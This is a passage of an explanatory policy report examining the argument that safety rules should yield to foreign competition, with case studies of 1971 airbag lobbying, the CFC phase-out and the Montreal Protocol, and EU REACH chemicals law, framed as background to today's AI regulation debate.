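# "Foreign rivals will win": the competitiveness argument against safety rules, from past industries to AI

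## The argument and how to check it

People who make the competitiveness argument say that a government should drop, weaken or delay a safety rule because foreign rivals who don't have to obey it will gain at the nation's expense. Industries have used this argument against limits on working hours, pollution, dangerous products and financial risk, and politicians now use it against rules for artificial intelligence.

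Ford's chairman, Henry Ford II, and its president, Lee Iacocca, made the argument to President Richard Nixon in a private meeting on the morning of 27 April 1971, according to PBS's *Nixon & Detroit* (2002). The federal road-safety agency wanted to require "passive restraints", usually airbags, on all new cars. *The case for some regulation*, an article on the politics of car safety, quotes Nixon's secret tape of the meeting. Iacocca told him that "safety has really killed all our business", that it would feed inflation, and that Japanese carmakers were ready to step in. On another White House tape, in a transcript from the Nixon Library, a speaker judges airbags by the "competitive position" of American cars against Japanese and Swedish ones.

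Fifty-five years later, President Donald Trump made the same case about AI and China. On 21 September 2026 he wrote, "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" *AI regulation could boost US security and slow China, analysis says* (2026) reports this alongside an analysis that argues the opposite. The AI version of the argument, called the race claim here, is usually that rules on American developers would let China take the lead.

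The competitiveness argument is different from a complaint that a rule is expensive, which Iacocca also made. During the debate over the 1970 Clean Air Act, he wrongly warned of huge price increases, a halt to American car production after 1 January 1975 and "irreparable damage to the U.S. economy" (Porter and van der Linde, 1995, *Toward a New Conception of the Environment-Competitiveness Relationship*). Nothing in that warning depends on foreign competition. One way to tell the two complaints apart is to imagine every country adopting the rule on the same day, which would leave the cost complaint intact but remove most of the competitiveness argument. *The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Competitiveness* (Dechezleprêtre and Sato, 2017) makes the same distinction, attributing competitiveness effects to differences between the rules that competing firms face, so that firms under identical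 rules experience none.

### Five steps

Spelled out, the argument runs like this:

1. The rule raises producers' costs or slows their work.
2. Rivals abroad do not have to obey it.
3. Business or technical leadership therefore moves to those rivals.
4. The nation's loss is large and lasting.
5. The loss outweighs the safety gained.

The argument fails if any one of its five steps is wrong, even if the other four seem sound. Suppose a factory at home and a factory abroad can both make a product for $100, and the foreign factory pays another $5 to ship it to the home market. The government then passes a safety rule that adds $2 to the cost of making the product at home.

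The $2 is a forecast, and forecasts of this kind tend to be too high. Porter and van der Linde say this is because the estimates often come from firms that oppose the rule, and because they assume nobody will find a cheaper way to comply. They cite a study of pulp and paper mills in which compliance cost $4.00 to $5.50 per ton, while the industry had first estimated $16.40. If the $2 were too high by a similar proportion, the actual figure would be about 60 cents.

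A *unilateral rule* binds only producers in one country or bloc, but many safety rules apply to everything sold in a country, wherever it was made. In an earlier policy brief with the same title, Dechezleprêtre and Sato (2014) point out that limits on car exhaust apply equally to domestic and foreign makers, and that domestic makers may even gain sales if they cope better. The 1971 proposal covered all new cars, so a Toyota sold in Ohio would also have needed passive restraints. Iacocca's Japanese rivals could have gained from the rule only if it cost Ford more than it cost them, or if buyers responded to higher prices by choosing smaller cars.

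Foreign producers sometimes comply with a rule that does not legally bind them. *Unbundling the Pollution Haven Hypothesis* (Taylor, 2004) describes a model in which factories at home and abroad buy the same component, which gets cheaper as suppliers make more of it. If the country with the strict rule is a big enough market, the clean version becomes cheaper, and foreign factories buy it to save money. Economists call the general pattern the "California effect", because California's market is large enough to spread its product standards elsewhere.

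But suppose the rule does cost $2 and the foreign factory really is exempt. The home product now costs $102 and the import still costs $105, so the home product still wins because of the $5 shipping. If a more efficient foreign factory can produce the goods for $96, they arrive at $101, which is more than the home product's $100 before the rule but less than its $102 after. In that case the rule does cause the home industry to lose. At a production cost of $94, the import arrives at $99 and wins with or without the rule. **The rule decides the outcome only when the foreign factory's cost lies between $95 and $97.** If it is below $95, the home industry will probably blame the rule even though it would have lost without it.

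In real markets, buyers do not all switch at once, because products differ and buyers have habits. Shipping costs also protect the home firm only in its home market. In a third country, where both firms pay the same freight, the full $2 counts against the home firm. Still, the example is fairly close to the usual case in pollution control. *Footloose and Pollution-Free* (Ederington, Levinson and Minier, 2003) reports that in most industries the cost of cutting pollution is a small part of total cost, and that the industries with the largest such costs are also the least able to move. The same reasoning applies when a rule delays a firm instead of raising its costs. A firm loses its lead to a three-month safety review only if its nearest rival is less than three months behind.

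A country that loses sales in one industry also does not necessarily lose national wealth. Dechezleprêtre and Sato cite the economist Paul Krugman's warning against treating a country like a firm. Firms competing for one market gain at each other's expense, but countries mostly don't, because a more productive neighbour buys more exports and sells cheaper inputs. Workers and capital can move to other industries, though slowly and painfully in some towns, and the cost gap closes if other governments adopt the same rule a few years later. Krugman's point has less force when military power is at stake, because one country's gain can then be another's loss. This is a large part of why the race claim needs to be examined separately.

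Finally, the loss has to be bigger than the benefit. Suppose the foreign firm with the $96 product takes the whole market, and the country ends up $40 million a year poorer after displaced workers have found other jobs. Suppose also that the government values preventing a death at $10 million. If the rule prevents ten deaths a year, it is worth $100 million a year and the country should keep it. If it prevents only three, it is worth $30 million a year, which is less than the loss, and the industry has a case.

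Someone who gives each of the five steps an 80% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones hold, should give the whole argument about 33%. This calculation is easy to misuse, because the steps are matters of degree and, in an industry with thin margins, cheap shipping and movable plants, the third may be close to certain once the first two hold. But it shows why evidence for only one step, usually the first, does little to establish the whole argument.

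### Leakage, pollution havens and the Porter hypothesis

When production moves to a place where the rule does not apply, the harm may move with it, which is called *leakage*. If a country's rule cuts its own carbon emissions by 100 tonnes and emissions abroad rise by 30 tonnes as a result, leakage is 30% and global emissions fall by only 70 tonnes. Carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it is emitted, so leakage directly reduces the rule's benefit. River pollution is local, so the home country still gets a cleaner river even if the pollution now harms people elsewhere.

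Leakage in this strict sense includes only what the policy causes, which makes it the relevant sense for judging a rule. Dechezleprêtre and Sato mention a looser usage that counts all emissions embodied in traded goods, whatever caused the trade. If a country imports more steel because foreign wages are low, that counts as leakage only in the looser sense.

Economists have two conflicting expectations about what strict rules do to an industry. One, the *pollution haven hypothesis*, is that dirty production ends up in countries with lax rules. Taylor traces the modern version to a model he and Brian Copeland published in 1994, during the quarrel over the North American Free Trade Agreement, when critics predicted pollution for Mexico and lost jobs for the United States and Canada. In the model, a rich country chooses strict rules, which make dirty goods expensive to produce, and a poor country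 chooses lax ones. When the two begin to trade freely, dirty production moves to the poor country.

Taylor separates this from the *pollution haven effect*, which is only that tightening a rule reduces exports of the affected goods or increases imports of them. The effect can be real even if the hypothesis is false, because wages, skills, raw materials and transport also influence where factories go and can easily outweigh the rule. A lobbyist who cites evidence of the effect has therefore shown that the rule shifts trade in the expected direction, but not that the shift is large, which the competitiveness argument requires.

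The *Porter hypothesis* is the opposite view, that well-designed strict rules can push firms into innovations that recover some or all of the cost of complying, and sometimes more. In *The Porter Hypothesis at 20*, Ambec and colleagues (2013) trace arguments that pollution controls lead businesses to waste less back to the 1800s, and credit Michael Porter with bringing the idea into mainstream business and policy debate. The reasoning is that pollution is often wasted material, and that managers with limited attention overlook savings until a rule makes them look. Porter and van der Linde's examples include the Robbins Company, a Massachusetts jewellery maker that faced closure for breaking its discharge permits. Instead of building a conventional treatment plant for about $500,000, it spent $220,000 on a system that recycled all its plating water. The system saved more than $115,000 a year,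 so it paid for itself in about two years.

Karen Palmer, Wallace Oates and Paul Portney objected in the same journal issue that if such savings were common, profit-seeking firms would find them without a regulator. According to their figures, reported in the Wilson Quarterly's *Do Green Regulations Pay?*, Americans spent $102 billion on pollution control in 1992, while estimated savings of this kind came to less than $2 billion. Porter and van der Linde also attach a condition to their own claim that people who quote them tend to forget. Adopting a standard early gives a country's firms an advantage abroad only if other countries later adopt similar standards. The Superfund law made American firms expert at cleaning up abandoned waste sites, but that expertise is worth little abroad if no other country requires the work.

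### Three questions for every case

*Was the claim true?* It was if foreign rivals gained and the rule was the reason. Trade and production figures can show whether rivals gained. Judging whether the rule was the reason requires a *counterfactual*, an estimate of what would have happened to the industry without the rule. Suppose domestic firms' share of a country's market falls from 60% to 40% in the decade after a rule. If domestic firms' share in a similar country with no such rule fell from 60% to 43% over the same period, the rule probably explains about three of the twenty lost percentage points.

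Researchers can't observe what would have happened without a rule, so they have to estimate it. Taylor describes how List, Millimet and McHone did this for an American clean-air rule that required owners who modified part of a plant to bring the whole plant up to stricter standards. They matched plants in New York counties where the rule was expensive to meet with similar plants in counties where it was cheap, and compared how often owners modified them. Because the counties might have differed in other ways, the researchers repeated the comparison for clean industries, which the rule should hardly affect, and subtracted that difference from the first.

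International comparisons are harder because governments sometimes exempt the exporters they most want to protect, as Dechezleprêtre and Sato point out. A simple comparison can then make a rule look harmless because the vulnerable firms never had to follow it.

*Was the claim strategic?* A claim is strategic if somebody makes it because it helps to defeat a rule, whether or not they believe it. Internal documents are the best evidence, particularly forecasts that a company made for its own planning. Statements to investors are also useful because the company has different incentives when it makes them. A company that warns legislators of ruin but tells shareholders to expect no material effect has misled one of the two audiences. A claim made in private can still be strategic. Nixon promised his visitors "complete confidence", according to the transcript on PBS's *rollover* site, but he could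 stop the rule, so they still had a reason to say whatever would persuade him.

A change of position is weaker evidence than a recorded forecast. Iacocca, by then chairman of Chrysler, later accepted a safety award for putting driver-side airbags in all its American-built 1990 cars, and said that airbags had "proved reliable" and saved lives. The consumer campaigner Ralph Nader, in *Airbags and Nixon*, calls this a complete reversal. It may have been, but engineers had had nearly two decades to improve airbags, and Iacocca's praise for their reliability doesn't show what he believed about Japanese competition in 1971. A reversal is stronger evidence when only the speaker's interests have changed, not the facts.

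It also helps to look at what people say about safety rules when foreign competition is not a concern. *The Industrial Revolution*, a history that covers Britain's Factory Acts, which restricted work in mills, observes that economic experts gave little weight to protecting human life even where there was no reason to fear foreign competition. So fear of foreign rivals cannot have been their whole reason. The book does not call opponents of the Acts callous, and a general distrust of regulation would explain their position as well as bad faith would.

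A firm's motive for making the competitiveness argument doesn't show whether the argument is true. The firm whose foreign rival produces at $96 is right that it will lose the market under the rule, but it would have had the same motive to say so if the rival's cost had been $110. People can also make the argument sincerely and be wrong. The trade unionist Tom Mann wrote in 1891 that most Lancashire cotton workers opposed a shorter working day, because they believed foreign competition ruled it out unless their competitors cut hours too. It is hard to call this belief a lobbying tactic, since the workers were arguing against their own leisure, but they could still have been wrong about the cotton trade. People who want rules can also sincerely hold views that serve their interests. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, in Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest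 problem*, says that many views about AI safety are "very genuinely held" and also describes how much the firms that hold them stand to lose to cheaper competitors.

*If true, would the claim have justified dropping the rule?* The answer depends on how the harm the rule prevented compares with the loss. Dechezleprêtre and Sato, for example, put the estimated health benefits of the US Clean Air Act at roughly 100 times its employment costs. A real loss may also call for a response short of repeal, such as delaying the rule, compensating the exposed firms, imposing a charge on imports or reaching an agreement with the rival country.

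### How the cases were chosen

The past cases come from chemicals, tobacco, finance and fossil fuels. They are included because someone made the argument, or a similar one, on the record, and enough time has passed to compare the prediction with what happened. The report also covers three industries in which foreign rivals did gain, because the selection would otherwise lean towards famous predictions that failed.

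These cases are not a random sample. Lawsuits forced tobacco companies to open their files, so there is far more evidence of their motives than of motives in industries that nobody sued. Rules that governments abandoned after a warning about foreign rivals are hard to study because there is no regulated industry to measure, and some of those warnings may have been correct. Porter and van der Linde admit that a list of examples like theirs, however long, cannot replace testing across a wide range of industries. The same is true here, so the share of these cases in which the argument failed is not an estimate of how often it fails in general.

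## CFCs and the ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are nontoxic compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine that do not burn and hardly react with anything. By the mid-1970s manufacturers used them to cool refrigerators and air conditioners, propel the contents of spray cans, clean electronic parts and puff up plastic foam, according to *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy*, from the think tank IISD. Nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks CFCs down, so they drift up into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light knocks chlorine atoms loose. A chlorine atom helps turn ozone into ordinary oxygen and comes out of the reactions unchanged, so one atom can destroy many ozone molecules. Ozone absorbs ultraviolet radiation that damages living cells. According to the law professor Robert Rabin's *EPA Regulation of Chlorofluorocarbons* (1981), the working estimate at the time was that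 each 1% loss of ozone would raise the incidence of non-melanoma skin cancer by about 4%.

Two chemists at the University of California at Irvine, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, proposed this mechanism in 1974. The American chemical company DuPont had the most to lose, since it owned more than half of American CFC capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's. According to *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997), DuPont promised to stop production if credible research showed a significant threat, paid for some of the research along with other firms, and asked the government to wait two or three years for the results. A spokesman said that CFC-related industry contributed more than $8 billion a year to the American economy and employed more than 200,000 people. At this stage the company complained about cost and hardly mentioned foreign rivals.

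### A ban at home and a proposal to go further

Consumers acted before the government did. In 1975 Johnson Wax, a large maker of household products, announced it would stop using CFCs in its spray cans, and other firms followed. In 1978 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Food and Drug Administration banned nearly all aerosol uses. Resources' *Negotiating Agreements on Global Change* lists only Canada, Sweden, Norway and Denmark as taking similar action. The European Economic Community (EEC) adopted only a partial cut in aerosol use and a freeze on production capacity, and companies such as Britain's ICI kept selling CFCs to firms that filled spray cans.

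On 7 October 1980 the EPA announced that it was considering limits on all the other uses. The National Academy of Sciences had just estimated that emissions at the 1977 rate would eventually destroy 16.5% of the ozone layer. The agency knew it could not solve the problem alone, because the United States produced only about a third of world emissions. It calculated, according to Rabin, that an immediate 70% cut in American emissions would reduce eventual ozone loss only from 32% to 26% if no other country acted. So it proposed freezing American output at its current level and making deeper cuts when foreign producers took corresponding steps.

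DuPont and other producers and users organised the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy to fight the proposal. The argument against acting alone was that producers in Europe and Japan would take American markets, and that the ozone layer would be no safer because other countries would keep emitting CFCs. DuPont made this case most clearly a few years later. In its position statement of September 1986, it cited "significant trade and economic equity questions" and concluded that only cooperation among countries would work. In 1987 the company told Congress that there was "no immediate crisis that demands unilateral regulation", according to *Du Pont*, a hostile case study of the firm.

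The freeze would not have been expensive. *Economic Impact Assessment of a Chlorofluorocarbon Production Cap* (Palmer and Quinn, 1981), a RAND study made to assist the rulemaking, estimated that it would cost the American economy no more than $342 million in total from 1980 to 1990. That is about $34 million a year, less than 0.5% of the $8 billion a year that DuPont's spokesman had claimed for the industry. The study warned that a cap would also transfer wealth away from firms that used CFCs and from their customers.

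The EPA's proposal then stalled, mostly for reasons unrelated to trade. New National Academy reports in 1982 and 1983 lowered the expected ozone loss to between 2% and 4%, and the Reagan administration disliked the proposal. Maxwell and Briscoe judge that by then the industry hardly needed a lobbying organisation.

### Did Europe take the business?

Maxwell and Briscoe report an estimate that DuPont and other American makers lost 20% of the global market because of the 1978 ban. This is the best evidence for the competitiveness argument in the CFC case, but it does not settle the matter, which also depends on who gained that share.

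The European Commission's *Annexes to COM(1985)644* (1985) give European output of CFC-11 and CFC-12, the two most common types. The UNFCCC, the United Nations climate body, has the matching world figures, but these leave out some countries, including the Soviet Union and China.

| Tonnes of CFC-11 and CFC-12 | 1976 | 1978 | 1984 |
|---|---|---|---|
| World output | 750,561 | 680,934 | 694,462 |
| EEC output | 326,433 | 307,033 | 310,193 |
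| EEC share of world output | 43% | 45% | 45% |
| EEC exports | 83,578 | 82,236 | 103,420 |
| EEC sales for aerosols | 176,914 | 150,424 | 114,657 |

Europe's output in 1984 was only 1% above its level in the year of the ban and still below that of 1976, even though the 1984 figure includes Greece and the earlier ones do not. Its share of the world total rose by about one percentage point in eight years. Exports grew by about 21,000 tonnes after 1978, but even if all of that growth had replaced American production, it would amount to only 3% of world output.

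American makers produced 238,000 tonnes in 1986, according to McDonald (1989), in *International Aspects of Restrictions on Ozone-Depleting Substances*, a report for the US Department of Energy. That was 32% of the world total. If they had lost twenty percentage points since the mid-1970s, they would have started with 52%. Europe had 43% in 1976, which would leave 5% for Japan, Canada, Spain and everyone else. I find that hard to believe, and the estimate makes more sense if it means American firms lost about a fifth of their own earlier sales.

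Most of those lost sales do not seem to have gone to foreign producers. World use of CFC-11 and CFC-12 in aerosols fell by about 213,000 tonnes between 1976 and 1984, according to UNFCCC's *CFC-12 Sales by End-Use Category* (2002) and *CFC-11 Sales by End-Use Category* (2002). Europe accounts for about 62,000 tonnes of the fall. The other 151,000 tonnes must have come from elsewhere, most likely the United States, because of its ban. American companies kept selling hairspray and deodorant with other propellants. DuPont lost customers at home to a different technology, and the ban would have kept ICI from selling CFCs for spray cans there too.

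Shipping costs made foreign rivals even less likely to take over the market, as in the earlier factory example. CFCs were cheap relative to the cost of shipping them, so producers built plants near their big markets.

The ban explains only part of the lost American demand. World output fell by 14% between 1974 and 1975, three years before the ban took effect, as customers abandoned spray cans and firms prepared for rules they expected. But DuPont was right that it had suffered. The fall in demand left American producers with idle plants, and CFC prices barely moved in real terms for more than a decade. Lower volume may also have reduced the economies of scale that had given DuPont its advantage.

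The country as a whole probably came out ahead. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Government Regulation* cites a World Resources Institute estimate that switching to substitutes saved American businesses and consumers more than $1.25 billion between 1974 and 1983, when most of the switching was in aerosols.

None of this fully tests what the Alliance feared in 1980. A limit on all uses would have made CFCs more expensive for American makers of refrigerators and circuit boards, while their Japanese competitors could still buy them cheaply. A ban on spray-can propellants had no such effect. The RAND estimate suggests that the disadvantage would have been slight, but no government tested this.

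The Alliance's environmental claim was closer to the truth. World output of the two chemicals fell below 600,000 tonnes in 1982 and then recovered to about 806,000 by 1987, almost its 1974 peak. The growth came from refrigeration and foam, in countries that would have bought more refrigerators whatever the Americans did about aerosols. It was not leakage, which would have raised European aerosol use; that use fell by 35% between 1976 and 1984. American action alone would have been inadequate, but "no safer" was an exaggeration. The EPA expected a 70% American cut to preserve six percentage points of ozone, which, on the estimate Rabin reports, would have prevented a rise of roughly 24% in non-melanoma skin cancer.

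### Why the industry changed sides

In September 1986 the Alliance backed an international limit on CFCs, and DuPont then announced its own support. DuPont had helped to arrange for the Alliance to go first. It was asking for common rules in place of national ones, as some AI companies do now.

DuPont attributed the change to science, and there was some new science. In 1985 British scientists had reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, the "ozone hole", which none of the models had predicted. But researchers were still arguing about its cause, and DuPont did not rely on it in its statement. The company maintained that current emissions posed no immediate hazard and that measurements showed no persistent change in total ozone. It was worried about growth in emissions. In June 1986 two of its scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, had run models with rising production and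 found significant ozone loss in almost every scenario. Their models and assumptions resembled those in a World Meteorological Organization report from the year before, so the science explains only part of the change.

Scientific evidence better explains DuPont's next step, its decision to stop making CFCs altogether. Aircraft measurements published just after the Montreal treaty linked the ozone hole to chlorine, and in March 1988 an international panel reported that ozone was already disappearing over the northern hemisphere. DuPont announced its decision within a week of that report.

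The evidence for fear of domestic rules is more direct. Maxwell and Briscoe, who interviewed DuPont officials, report that Steed and the Alliance's director, Kevin Fay, both thought strict American regulation was inevitable unless the industry acted first. EPA officials were saying publicly that only an immediate 85% cut would stop chlorine from building up. A treaty negotiated with European governments was the milder option by comparison.

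Many people, including European producers, suspected a third motive, that DuPont had replacements ready to sell. Substitutes were commercially attractive because CFC-11 and CFC-12 earned little, and DuPont expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much in a market that only a few large firms could enter. Nobody would pay that price while the old chemicals remained legal, so the new market depended on regulation.

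However, a company with a big lead would have wanted a fast phase-out, and DuPont preferred a transition of twenty to thirty years over the EPA's ten. It had stopped funding research on alternatives in the early 1980s and said in 1986 that it needed about five years to produce them in volume. The suspicion fits its later conduct better. By 1991, with its investment in substitutes under way, DuPont was urging the EPA to speed up the US phase-out, after opposing unilateral rules for a decade. President George H. W. Bush then announced that the United States would finish by the end of 1995, about four years ahead of the treaty.

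I think DuPont acted when it did because it feared American regulation, and it did not mind the remedy because the new market could be more profitable. The ozone hole helped bring that regulation closer, whatever DuPont's scientists thought of it.

DuPont's conduct in 1980 suggests that foreign competition was not its main objection, even though its later change of side is what we would expect from a company that objected to acting alone. The EPA went a long way towards meeting that objection in 1980, when it offered to make all cuts beyond a freeze depend on foreign action, but DuPont organised an alliance to resist it. If DuPont had mainly been worried about foreign rivals, it could have accepted the freeze and spent the next six years lobbying Brussels and Tokyo.

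### How the Montreal Protocol answered the objection

Governments signed the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer in September 1987. It required industrial countries to hold production and consumption of CFCs at 1986 levels from July 1989, and to cut them to 80% of those levels by July 1993 and 50% by July 1998. McDonald explains several details that bear directly on competitiveness.

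The treaty could not take effect until at least eleven countries accounting for two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it, so no country risked being bound while most of its rivals stayed free. It also defined consumption as production plus imports minus exports, which meant a government could not meet its limit by closing a factory and importing the same chemicals.

The trade rules required members to stop importing CFCs from countries outside the treaty from January 1990 and to stop exporting to them from January 1993. Members also had to list products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators, and ban imports of them from those countries a year later. They would then consider extending the ban to products made with CFCs but not containing them, which could have included televisions and computers. A country outside the treaty could avoid the bans only by complying with the treaty's main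 provisions.

A country that stayed out of the treaty to sell cheap refrigerators containing CFCs could, from about 1993, have sold them only to other non-members, and that market would have shrunk with each new member. This reversed the competitiveness argument, since a country would now lose trade by refusing the rule. The early signs were mixed. Taiwan, a non-member, removed eight CFCs from the list of chemicals it was encouraging local firms to make, but one of those firms still planned to start production in 1989.

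Poorer countries complained instead that rich ones had caused the problem. Those using less than 0.3 kilograms of CFCs per person a year could delay each deadline by ten years. China and India still held off joining, apparently to see what help they would get. At London in 1990, governments agreed to create a fund to help poorer countries pay for the change, and to end CFC production by 2000. They rejected compulsory licensing of the new technology, a decision that suited DuPont.

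The treaty did penalize the United States in one way for having acted first. Because the treaty measured cuts from 1986 levels, Europe could meet the 50% target by removing CFCs from spray cans, which accounted for 53% of its use of CFC-11 and CFC-12. The Americans had already made that easy cut and got no credit for it. They had to start on refrigeration and foam, where substitutes were harder to find. If the Alliance had made this argument in 1980, it would have been a good one, though it supports a fairer baseline rather than delay.

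The United States also protected its firms with a tax. Congress taxed ozone-depleting chemicals, applied the same tax to imports and refunded it on exports, according to the Institute for Local Self-Reliance's *CFC Phaseout*. It also taxed imported goods made with the chemicals. A country can adopt such a tax without waiting for a treaty.

ACHR News' *Alliance Urges Continued Support for Montreal Protocol* (2002) reports that the Alliance, by then under a slightly different name, was urging every country to comply with the Protocol. Its members had already paid for the change, so they had good reason to want foreign competitors to do the same.

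### What the phase-out cost

World CFC production fell from 1.1 million tons in 1986 to 63 tons in 2010, according to the Progressive Policy Institute. The European chemical industry had warned of "very large" costs and of smaller firms going out of business, according to *Cry Wolf*, a collection of such predictions compiled by the campaign group ChemSec. In 1993 carmakers expected the phase-out to add $650 to $1,200 to the price of a new car, because of its air conditioning. An estimate four years later put the increase at $40 to $400. *The High Cost Of Cool*, from the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute, forecast costs of $44.5 billion to $99.4 billion over ten years for American refrigeration and air conditioning alone.

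ChemSec also cites a 2006 study for the European Commission, which found that replacing ozone-depleting chemicals cost 30% less overall than predicted. That is a much smaller error than the car example suggests, but the overall figure is a better guide than an example chosen by a campaign group. ChemSec's other well-known figure comes from comparing two EPA estimates. In 1988 the agency estimated that halving CFC production would cost $3.55 per kilogram, and in 1993 that ending it would cost $2.45. Both numbers are forecasts, so the comparison shows that the agency became more optimistic, but not what anyone paid.

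Costs stayed low partly because CFCs made up a small part of the cost of the products that contained them. If a $500 refrigerator holds $2 worth of CFC and the substitute costs ten times as much, the refrigerator costs $518. Some users also needed no substitute chemical. Electronics firms began cleaning circuit boards with water or redesigned the process so the boards needed no cleaning, and DuPont lost the most profitable part of its remaining CFC business. Pew reports that Northern Telecom spent $1 million on new equipment and saved $4 million on chemicals and waste disposal.

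The Alliance had said that industries using CFCs would suffer abroad. *Environmental Regulation, Comparative Advantage and the Porter Hypothesis* examines exports of refrigerators, freezers and air conditioners, with attention to the United States and Denmark, which it identifies as the two most active regulators of CFCs. It claims to find clear evidence for the Porter hypothesis. Two countries are a small sample, and American exporters could have done well or badly for other reasons, but the finding is at least not what the competitiveness argument predicts.

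### Whether waiting cost years of protection

The EPA proposed its freeze in October 1980, and the Protocol's freeze began in July 1989. If every producer had stayed at the 1980 level, the world would have made about 400,000 tonnes less CFC-11 and CFC-12 between 1983 and 1987. That is seven or eight months' output at the 1980 rate, and an American freeze alone would have achieved only part of that reduction. The calculation leaves out CFC-113, an electronics solvent whose production was growing quickly.

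The lost work on substitutes probably mattered more than the lack of a freeze. DuPont had identified several possible replacements by 1980, but it stopped funding the research because no limit seemed likely in the early 1980s. In 1986 it said it could sell replacements in volume within about five years, given the right incentives. If a credible limit had existed in 1981, they might have been ready around 1986 instead of still being about five years away. Five years of American CFC output at the 1986 rate comes to about 1.2 million tonnes. American action could have directly prevented at most that much, and in practice less, because a phase-out takes time.

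Waiting was easier to defend at the time than it is now. Resources' *The Chlorofluorocarbon Problem*, an early assessment, argued against sweeping action while the science was so uncertain, though it also warned that the cost of delay would rise sharply as damage became hard to reverse. The falling estimates of 1982 and 1983 seemed to support waiting. But *Technical Options for Reducing Chlorofluorocarbon Emissions* (Mooz, Dole and colleagues, 1982) examined about 100 ways of cutting emissions and found nine that looked usable without serious nationwide economic effects, so the government could have started with those.

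Acting alone might also have delayed a treaty. The EPA proposed only a freeze partly because it worried that deep American cuts might make foreign producers think the problem had shrunk. The American aerosol ban of 1978 is evidence against this. Rabin describes Europe's partial aerosol limits and its cap on capacity as responses to the ban, and American producers who had already lost their spray-can business had a strong interest in seeing European producers regulated too.

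## The European Union's chemicals law, REACH

The European Union adopted REACH (Registration, Evaluation, Authorisation and Restriction of Chemicals), its general law on chemical safety, in 2006, and it came into force in 2007. No treaty bound the EU's main competitors to similar rules, as one had when the EU phased out CFCs. REACH covers about 30,000 substances, so its opponents could claim that it threatened most of European manufacturing.

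Under the earlier rules, a company had to test any substance that came onto the market after 1981, but it could go on selling an older one unless public authorities showed that it was dangerous. Older substances made up most of the market, and the authorities evaluated few of them. *Analysis of the costs and benefits of the new EU chemicals Policy* (Ostertag, Marscheider-Weidemann and colleagues, 2004) counts only about 40 that the EU's programme had evaluated since 1993.

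REACH moved the burden of proof to companies. Anyone who makes or imports more than one tonne of a substance a year must *register* it with a European agency and supply safety data. Larger tonnages require more data, and above ten tonnes the company must also assess whether people can use the substance safely. For the most dangerous substances, such as those that cause cancer, companies need *authorisation*, a time-limited permission to keep using them. The EU can also impose a *restriction*, which limits or bans particular uses. Companies had until 2018 to register the last of the existing substances.

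Importers have to register on the same terms as European producers, so an American dye sold in Italy needs the same safety data as an Italian one. This removes much of the competitiveness argument inside Europe, but the European Commission's *Extended Impact Assessment* (2003) identifies two gaps. A foreign factory can use unregistered chemicals to make a shirt and sell it in Europe. And in a market such as Brazil, a European exporter may compete with a firm that doesn't sell to Europe and so never pays for registration. The Commission thought such firms were few, because Europe made up 27.5% of the world market, but it had no statistics on them.

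### Two million jobs

The Commission, which drafts EU laws, published its plan in February 2001. BDI, the federation of German industries, then hired the consultancy Arthur D. Little to estimate the damage to Germany. The French chemical industry and government hired another consultancy, Mercer.

Nordbeck and Frohwein (2003), researchers at an environmental institute in Leipzig, report that the first German study projected losses of 1.4% to 20.2% of Germany's manufacturing output and 150,000 to 2.35 million jobs, depending on the scenario. The highest job figure was about twice the entire workforce of the EU chemical industry, which the Commission put at 1.2 million. Most of the job losses in that scenario therefore had to come from industries that buy chemicals, such as textiles and cars.

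The consultants revised their forecasts as the Commission revised its plan. ChemSec and Ostertag and colleagues report the later versions.

| Forecast | Version of the plan | Loss of output | Jobs lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 2002 | White Paper of 2001 | 0.4–6.4% of value added | 150,000–2.35 million |
| Germany, 2003 | Draft of May 2003 | 4.7% of value added | 1.74 million |
| Germany, 2004 | Proposal of October 2003 | 2.7–3.3% of industrial production | 1–1.23 million |
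| France, 2004 | Proposal of October 2003 | 1.6% of GDP | 360,000 |

Arthur D. Little, the consultancy that had produced the industry's warnings, also wrote a study for the European Parliament's industry committee, which had to judge those warnings. The study forecast a loss of 2.9% of GDP and 24.7% of production, according to CORDIS's *REACH to stifle innovation hears Parliament committee*.

By the summer of 2003 the argument had support well beyond company executives. *Bulldozing REACH* (2005), an account of the lobbying by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, quotes Eggert Voscherau, a senior executive of the German chemical company BASF and president of the industry association Cefic, as saying in July that "we are in effect going to de-industrialise Europe". Agence Europe's *German government, chemical industry and trade unions* (2003) reports that in August the German environment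 and economy ministers issued a joint warning with the chemical industry and its trade union. The union's members had the most to gain from safer workplaces, so its fear for jobs was probably sincere.

BDI presented its second study in Brussels on 16 September (Carstens, 2003, *Chemicals policy 'threatens German jobs'*). Four days later Tony Blair, Jacques Chirac and Gerhard Schröder, the leaders of Britain, France and Germany, wrote to the Commission's president, Romano Prodi. They feared "risks of deindustrialization and loss of international competitivity of Europe's industry", according to Leblond (2003, *European Commission presents draft legislation for chemicals regulation*). The Danish prime minister told his parliament that they also wanted competitiveness ministers to play an effective part in handling the law (Jespersen and Rasmussen, 2003, *Spm. nr. S 836*). Until then, environment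 ministers had led the work.

Foreign competitors opposed REACH, even though the competitiveness argument implied that they would gain from it. The American chemical industry campaigned against the law with help from four US government agencies. The APEC Chemical Dialogue, a forum linked to the Asia-Pacific trade group, called it "overly expansive, burdensome and costly" in a letter that APEC published. These objections make sense if exporters to Europe expected to pay for registration too, or feared that other countries would copy the law. The United States, Europe's main competitor, also encouraged European governments to worry about foreign competition. Corporate Europe Observatory quotes a cable from the US secretary of state, Colin Powell, advising diplomats to lobby national governments because they would be "much more sensitive to impacts on EU competitiveness".

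### How the German study reached its figures

Arthur D. Little's consultants first interviewed companies in selected industries about the cost of registering substances, the time it would take and the trade secrets they might have to disclose. They then rated each industry on how intense its competition was, how easily it could move production abroad and how much it needed to be near its customers. They added the ratings into an "industry factor", which they used to convert these burdens into lost production. They extrapolated from these industries to all of manufacturing, then to the whole German economy, and finally turned the percentage of lost production into a percentage of lost jobs.

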